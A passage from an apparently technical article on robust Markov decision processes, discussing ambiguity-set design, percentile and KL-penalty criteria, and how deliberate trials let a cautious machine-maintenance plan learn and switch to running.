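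An ambiguity set that fits the errors more closely can make the robust plan less conservative. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, note that errors in different states often have a common cause, such as a patient's genetics. They model each row of the transition matrix as a mixture, with known weights, of a few uncertain distributions, so an error in one distribution affects many rows. In two examples, this gave better worst-case and nominal rewards than a set with a separate budget for each state. Ho and colleagues also note that a shared budget for the actions in a state typically performs better than separate sets for each action.

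The shape of the ambiguity set can greatly affect a robust controller's cost. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) compares three robust controllers for an inventory problem with regular and express orders. A conventional Wasserstein controller had an average cost of 808 over ten steps, while a version that learned the shape of its set from the control task averaged 398. This is evidence that a better set lowers cost, but it doesn't show that robustness itself does, since all three controllers are robust.

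A percentile criterion accounts for likelihood directly by choosing the plan that reaches the highest value with a given probability. After two failures in 20 runs, the Bayesian planner finds that the value of running the machine is at least 55.6 with probability 80%, and at least 47.8 with probability 90%. It therefore runs the machine at the 80% level and maintains it at the 90% level. With many uncertain rows, the planner has to estimate the percentile by evaluating plans on sampled models, which is practical for comparing a few plans but not for searching among all of them.

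Soft criteria, which penalise divergence from the nominal model instead of limiting it, can also account for likelihood. If q holds the observed frequencies from n observations, n times the reversed KL divergence equals the drop in the log-likelihood of the data when p replaces q. After two failures in 20 runs, a failure probability of 0.25 gives a log-likelihood 1.45 lower than 0.1 does, which makes the record about 4.3 times less probable. The planner still has to choose the size of the penalty. Affognon and colleagues suggest estimating a KL radius from resampled data and choosing the penalty to match it.

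The other part of the objection is that a worst-case plan doesn't learn. Re-estimating the model and solving again as data arrive shrinks the ambiguity set, but only in the rows the plan visits. A planner who always maintains the machine never sees how often running machines fail, so the radius for that row stays at 0.192 and the plan never changes.

Deliberate trials solve this problem, and the losses can be small. Running a machine for one period and then maintaining it gains 5 − 22.5x compared with maintaining throughout, where x is the failure probability. An owner of 1,000 machines could run 100 of them for one period and keep the other 900 on the cautious plan. This would lose 175 in total if x is 0.3 and gain 275 if x is 0.1. If ten of the 100 fail, the record becomes 12 failures in 120 runs, the radius falls to 0.032 and the worst-case failure probability falls to 0.154. The robust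 plan then switches to running, which is worth 25.2 more per machine if the estimated failure probability of 0.1 is right.
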